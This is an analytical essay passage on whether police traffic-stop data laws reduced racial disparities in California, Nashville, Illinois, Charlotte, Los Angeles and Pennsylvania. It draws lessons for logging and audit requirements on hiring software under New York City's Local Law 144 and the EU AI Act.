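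Some of this narrowing may be arithmetic, because PPIC subtracts one group's stop rate from the other's. If police halve their stops of everyone, the gap halves too, even though the ratio between the two rates stays the same. In 2012, Nashville police made 1,275 stops per 1,000 Black residents of driving age and 792 per 1,000 white residents, according to *An Analysis of the Metropolitan Nashville Police Department's Traffic Stop Practices* (Chohlas-Wood, Goel and colleagues, 2018). By 2017, the rates had fallen to 623 and 433. The gap had shrunk by 61%, but police still stopped Black residents 44% more often than white residents, compared with 61% more often in 2012. Fewer stops benefit the people who would have been stopped, but they don't show that officers are choosing drivers more fairly.

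PPIC found no broad decline in racial disparities during stops. After adjusting for the reason for the stop, the agency and other factors, police in 2023 were 8.5 percentage points more likely to search a Black person they had stopped than a white person, a gap that had widened somewhat since 2019. In one improvement, police now found contraband slightly more often when they searched Black people than when they searched white people. Gaebler and Goel's test would be inconclusive because the search rate was higher for Black people and the hit rate was slightly higher too.

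Differences in treatment continued after the study period. The California Attorney General's Office reported in *California Racial and Identity Profiling Advisory Board Releases Report* that in 2024, officers took more actions per stop, on average, when stopping Black and Native American people.

### How missing records could look like progress

PPIC warns that some patterns in the data suggest agencies may not have reported all their stops, at least temporarily. Missing stops could affect one of the study's more encouraging results: the share of police-department stops that ended with no enforcement, not even a warning, fell from 14% to 7%. PPIC takes this as a sign that officers became more selective about whom they stopped.

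Under-reporting could produce the same figures. A ticket normally leaves a court record and an arrest leaves a jail record, but a stop that ends without either may leave only a radio call or some video. An officer who skips the form for such a stop is unlikely to be caught. PPIC does not say which stops might be missing, so this explanation is an inference.

Suppose a department makes 1,000 stops a year, of which 140 end with no enforcement and 150 include a search. The next year its officers behave the same way but file no form for 75 of the 140. The department now reports 925 stops, and the share that ended with no enforcement falls from 14% to 7%. If none of the missing stops included a search, the search rate rises from 15% to 16%. If most of the 75 drivers were Black, the racial gap in stops narrows. The department seems to have become more selective and fairer, although its officers'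 behavior has not changed.

But unreported stops of this kind can't explain most of California's decline. Police departments reported about 128,000 fewer stops with no enforcement in 2023 than in 2019, while their total for all stops fell by more than 600,000. Even if officers had left all 128,000 unreported, nearly four-fifths of the decline would remain unexplained. Comparing the forms with dispatch logs, as reporters did in Chicago, would show how many stops are missing.

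### What else changed

The law was only one of many influences on California's police during these years. Monthly stops fell from well over 300,000 to below 200,000 at the start of the pandemic, and a law already in force is very unlikely to have caused that drop. PPIC also lists the aftermath of George Floyd's murder by a Minneapolis police officer in 2020, new limits on pretextual stops, and officer shortages. Magnus Lofstrom, one of the researchers, described the study as "not an evaluation of the legislation itself" (PPIC, 2026).

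Data can also change police conduct through political pressure. In San Diego, police made more than 4,500 stops per 10,000 Black residents in 2019 and just under 2,500 in 2023, according to Axios' *Racial disparities in San Diego police stops are declining* (2024). At least four reports in a decade had found racial disparities there, and anger about them grew into a political movement. The reports may well have helped reduce stops, but the pandemic could also explain part of the decline.

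A reporting law is hard to evaluate because it often creates the first records, so there are no earlier records to compare them with. PPIC's figures start in 2019, after California's largest agencies had begun reporting. A logging law for AI could avoid this problem by requiring every company to keep logs from the same date but letting a randomly chosen half publish their results a year later. If the companies that published first improved faster, publication would be the likely reason.

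### Nashville

Traffic stops in Nashville fell by roughly 75% after an outside analysis of stop records, according to the Computational Policy Lab, which did the analysis while it was at Stanford. The mayor's office had asked the Policing Project to examine whether the stops were fair and whether they reduced crime. The request did not involve a state disclosure law.

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues found no evidence to support the Nashville police's defense of their many stops as a way to fight crime. Serious crime stayed steady from 2011 to 2017 while stops nearly halved, and weekly changes in an area's stops had no connection with changes in its crime. Only 1.6% of stops in 2017 ended with someone in custody. Because 125 officers made half the stops for non-moving violations, the department could have changed a great deal by talking to them.

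The table combines the study's figures with those in WPLN News' *Nashville police report major drop in traffic stops*.

| Year | Stops | Other events |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Almost 450,000 | Peak year |
| 2016 | Nearly 300,000 | Gideon's Army, a local activist group, publishes a report on racial disparities |
| 2017 | About 246,000 | An officer kills Jocques Clemmons after a traffic stop |
| 2018 | 204,400 | An officer kills Daniel Hambrick; new police training; the outside analysis appears in November |
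| 2019 | 55,667 | |

The fall of 73% in one year is too steep to be a continuation of the earlier decline. But the analysis came at the same time as new training, public anger over two deaths and the creation of a civilian oversight board, so nobody can say how much of the fall it caused. The findings did influence the training. Slides for new officers in 2016 told them to ask drivers for permission to search and to "GET A YES ANSWER". WPLN News reports that the department rewrote its training after the researchers found that stops rarely turned up contraband.

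After the reduction, police still stopped and searched Black drivers more often than white drivers. The reduction may also have been temporary. NewsChannel 5's *Nashville police ramp up traffic enforcement* later reported 38,812 stops so far that year, 24% more than at the same point a year earlier, with officers concentrating on dangerous driving.

Barry Friedman of the Policing Project thought police leaders were "a bit surprised to find the traffic stops weren't working", WPLN News reported. An employer may respond the same way to evidence that its hiring program rejects good workers, which also gives it a business reason to change the program. Evidence that the program rejects women more often may instead lead it to call a lawyer. Outcome fields are therefore useful for persuading companies as well as testing them.

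### Illinois and Charlotte

Illinois has had a stop-data law for much longer than California, with less encouraging results. WBEZ's *What we learned by analyzing 42 million Illinois traffic stop records* found that Black drivers' share of reported stops rose from 17.5% in 2004 to more than 30.5% in 2021 and 2022. Chicago police began shifting towards traffic stops in 2016, which probably explains part of the rise. Nearly two decades of published reports did not prevent the increase, though the law didn't necessarily make anything worse.

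A change in the benchmark made the trend harder to follow. The state's consultant put the Black share of Illinois drivers at just under 14% in 2020 and at 21% in later estimates, partly because it had started to base the estimate on drivers who were not at fault in crashes. If Black drivers account for 30.5% of stops, the disparity ratio is about 2.2 with the first estimate and about 1.5 with the second. The new method may be more accurate, but a state that changes its method should publish both sets of figures for a few years so that readers can tell whether an apparent improvement comes from the change in method.

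Charlotte's police collected stop data under North Carolina's law for more than 20 years. *Charlotte Police May Address Racial Imbalance in Traffic Stops* (Gaudet, November 2026) reported that police stopped Black drivers at a higher rate than white drivers every year, for every type of stop, and that citywide disparities in searches and arrests had grown. In *Charlotte policing data points to culture of racial disparity* (The Charlotte Post, 2026), civil-rights lawyer Jake Sussman said "study after study" had found the same problem.

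A scandal is the immediate reason that Charlotte's police chief, Estella Patterson, may now reconsider how her department makes traffic stops. *As Charlotte Confronts Racist Texts, Data Reveals Disparities in Police Stops* (McGlade and Gaudet, 2026) reports that in October she confirmed that seven officers had exchanged racist messages for years. Investigators had found the messages by chance during an unrelated case. The stop data didn't lead to a change by themselves, but they made it harder to dismiss the messages as the work of a few officers. North Carolina has repealed its traffic-stop data law, so future reporters may have less to work with.

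### Why Los Angeles and Pennsylvania reached different conclusions

Los Angeles police adopted a policy in March 2022 that limits stops for minor violations. Catalyst California, an advocacy group that wants the city to ban most of these stops, found in *Stop the Stops* (2026) that the policy had little lasting effect. Stops for minor violations fell from 20% of officer-initiated stops to 13% just after the policy began, then returned to about 20%. Black people, who are 8% of the city's residents, made up 31% of those stopped for minor violations in 2025. When officers searched someone during such a stop based solely on consent, they found evidence of a crime only 3% to 9% of the time.

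A share can stay constant while the number of stops falls, and the group acknowledges that stops of every type have generally declined since 2019. The low hit rate is more convincing evidence against these searches because it doesn't depend on the city's population. In November, LAist's *LAPD keeps stopping Black Angelenos at higher rates* (2026) also concluded that efforts to curb profiling had fallen short.

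City officials instead used a field in which officers have marked pretextual stops since April 2022. LAist notes that this data offers no comparison with the period before the policy. It also relies on officers to admit their motives. Catalyst California avoided both problems by counting every stop for a minor violation, but its count includes stops that weren't pretextual.

An inspection can find faults that neither measure would reveal. An audit of 300 stops involving a Los Angeles gang unit found violations of the rules on searches, cameras and documentation (Damien, 2026, *LAPD gang unit fell short on stop rules, audit finds*).

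A university team examined 423,007 Pennsylvania State Police stops from 2025 and found no substantive racial or ethnic disparities, for the third year in a row, according to WPXI's *Analysis finds no substantive disparities in Pennsylvania State Police traffic stops* (2026). Nearly 67% of the troopers' discretionary searches found contraband, far above the rate for consent searches in Los Angeles, although the two figures cover different kinds of search.

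The forces do different work. State troopers mostly patrol highways, and those in Pennsylvania stopped speeding drivers at an average of 21.7 miles an hour over the limit, where they have less discretion than they do over a broken tail light. The Los Angeles figures also use a different comparison, between the people stopped and the city's residents. Robin Engel, who led the Pennsylvania research, described its result as applying to "enforcement outcomes", meaning what troopers did after stopping someone, once legal and situational factors were accounted for. The acting commissioner went further when he cited the analysis as confirmation that troopers choose whom to stop fairly.

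Another difficulty is that the adjustments include the driver's compliance and the evidence of crime the trooper observed, both of which may depend on the trooper's judgment. If troopers describe Black drivers as uncooperative more readily than white drivers, adjusting for compliance will hide some of the bias. Nobody has shown that this happened in Pennsylvania, but outsiders can't easily check because the state's new law prevents them from getting record-level data through public-records requests.

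### The cost in time, and the fear of policing less

Police have long objected that filling in forms takes time from other work. Los Angeles officers spent 22,115 hours in 2025 stopping 53,986 people for minor violations, or about 25 minutes per person. A five-minute form for each person would add about 4,500 hours. The department could offset this noticeable burden by making about a sixth fewer of these stops.

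Catalyst California estimates that stops for minor violations cost $77.4 million a year, but it wrongly treats patrol officers as if they spent all their paid time on stops. It took the share of stop time spent on minor violations, 14.5%, and applied it to the whole cost of employing those officers. Officers recorded an average of about eight hours a year each on these stops, which comes to about $2 million in total at roughly $96 an hour. The true cost is higher because the records omit patrolling and paperwork, but they don't support an estimate of $77 million.

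A more serious objection is that scrutiny may make officers avoid stops they should make. The available evidence is somewhat reassuring. The Vera Institute of Justice's *Police Are Stopping Fewer Drivers* describes research in which limits on stops unrelated to safety reduced racial disparities without harming traffic safety or increasing crime. In Philadelphia, police made 70% fewer stops in 2022 than in 2019, yet more of their stops led to them finding a gun. The institute, which campaigns for such limits, accepts that too much else changed to attribute these results entirely to Philadelphia's law.

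These results come from decisions to make fewer low-value stops, so they don't measure the effect of reporting. An officer who skips stops to avoid paperwork might ignore a drunk driver as well as a broken tail light. PPIC recommends studying whether California's decline in stops had unintended consequences for public and traffic safety.

Companies could respond similarly to a logging law, by abandoning software or having a recruiter approve each result so that the decision no longer counts as automated. Abandoning a biased program is good unless the people who replace it are worse. A law that required the same records for human and automated decisions would remove this reason to switch.

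### Penalties for police who don't report

Some states can punish agencies that don't submit their stop data. Missouri's governor may withhold state funds from them, and Connecticut's budget office may order state funds withheld. In Texas, an agency whose chief intentionally fails to submit the data can owe up to $5,000 for each violation. Illinois's traffic-stop law sets no fine for agencies that fail to file.

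Reports of states using these powers are rare. Cutting a police department's funds is politically difficult and may hurt the residents the law is meant to protect. For a large department, $5,000 is a small sum. WBEZ found that the share of Illinois departments that didn't report had grown in the years leading up to 2022.

Even if states regularly penalized agencies for failing to file, they would miss agencies that file incomplete reports. The Chicago suburb of La Grange reported a single stop for 2022, which technically made it compliant. WBEZ found 155 cases since the law took effect in which an agency reported only one stop for a year. Chicago filed every year but omitted a huge number of stops. A logging law should therefore penalize missing records as well as missing reports.

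### New York City's hiring-tool law

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, is the best-known American test of mandatory disclosure about hiring software. The law bars employers from using a covered program unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the program in advance.

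The summary gives the rate at which the program selects people of each sex and racial group, and an impact ratio:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If a program passes 20% of women and 30% of men, the ratio for women is 0.67. US regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The law requires the employer to publish the ratio but not to improve it. The public gets no record-level data, so nobody outside can check the arithmetic or compare applicants with similar experience.

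Few employers published anything. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers had broken the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its program is covered. The city's rules apply only if the program's output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor or overrules a human judgment. An employer can say that its recruiters merely consider the score, and outsiders have no records to check that claim against.

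A December 2025 audit by New York's state comptroller examined the city's enforcement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints, and received two in two years. When the comptroller's staff tested the city's helpline, three-quarters of their calls about hiring software went to the wrong place. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

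Complaints were never likely to work, because an applicant often doesn't know that software scored her, let alone whether it discriminates.

The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, but each day of using an unaudited program is a separate violation, so a full year could cost an employer up to $546,500. If an audit costs $20,000, an employer that cared only about money would buy one when it thought the chance of paying that maximum was above about 4%. With two complaints in two years, many employers could reasonably think the chance is lower.

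Since the audit, the department has said it will act on most of the comptroller's recommendations, which include better handling of complaints and more active enforcement, so employers now have more reason to expect an inspection. But better enforcement won't settle which programs are covered. The city would also need to make employers record how they use each score, or make any employer that considers its program exempt explain why publicly.

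### Fines and inspections under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has much larger fines, and two of its three main levels can apply to logs.

| Breach | Maximum fine | Application to logs |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI in a way the Act bans | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover | None |
| Failing in the duties of a provider or deployer | €15 million or 3% | A high-risk system that can't keep logs, or a company that deletes its logs too early |
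| Giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information on request | €7.5 million or 1% | False or partial logs handed to a regulator |

The maximum fine is the higher of the two amounts for a large company and the lower for a small one. A start-up with a turnover of €10 million could therefore pay at most €300,000 for failing to keep logs. Each member state decides whether its public authorities can be fined at all. Separate fines for makers of general-purpose models do not cover logs of decisions about individuals.

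For hiring and lending systems, the logging fines cannot apply until the duty begins in December 2027. Even then, regulators will find some failures much easier to prove than others. A company that kept no logs, or deleted them after three months, has clearly broken the law. But a company that logged scores but not cut-offs could argue that the Act doesn't require cut-offs, because Article 12 doesn't list the fields for most systems. The fines will deter vague or unhelpful logging only if standards or later guidance specify what a log must contain.

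Europe's national authorities also have better means of finding violations than New York's department used. Under the EU's general rules for policing products, they can open investigations on their own initiative, make unannounced visits, demand documents, and obtain products under a false identity to test them. An inspector could pose as an employer, buy a scoring program and test its log with fictitious applicants. The authorities need enough staff to use these powers effectively.

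The size of the fine for missing records also affects whether a company keeps evidence against itself. If a complete log might expose a company to €50 million in discrimination claims, while deleting the log risks a €15 million fine, deletion could be the cheaper choice. Lawmakers could raise the fine, or they could let a court or regulator treat the missing records as evidence against the company. Under the US government's 1978 guidelines on employee selection, for example, if an employer had failed to keep the required data and employed unusually few members of a group, federal agencies could infer that its selection process had harmed that group.
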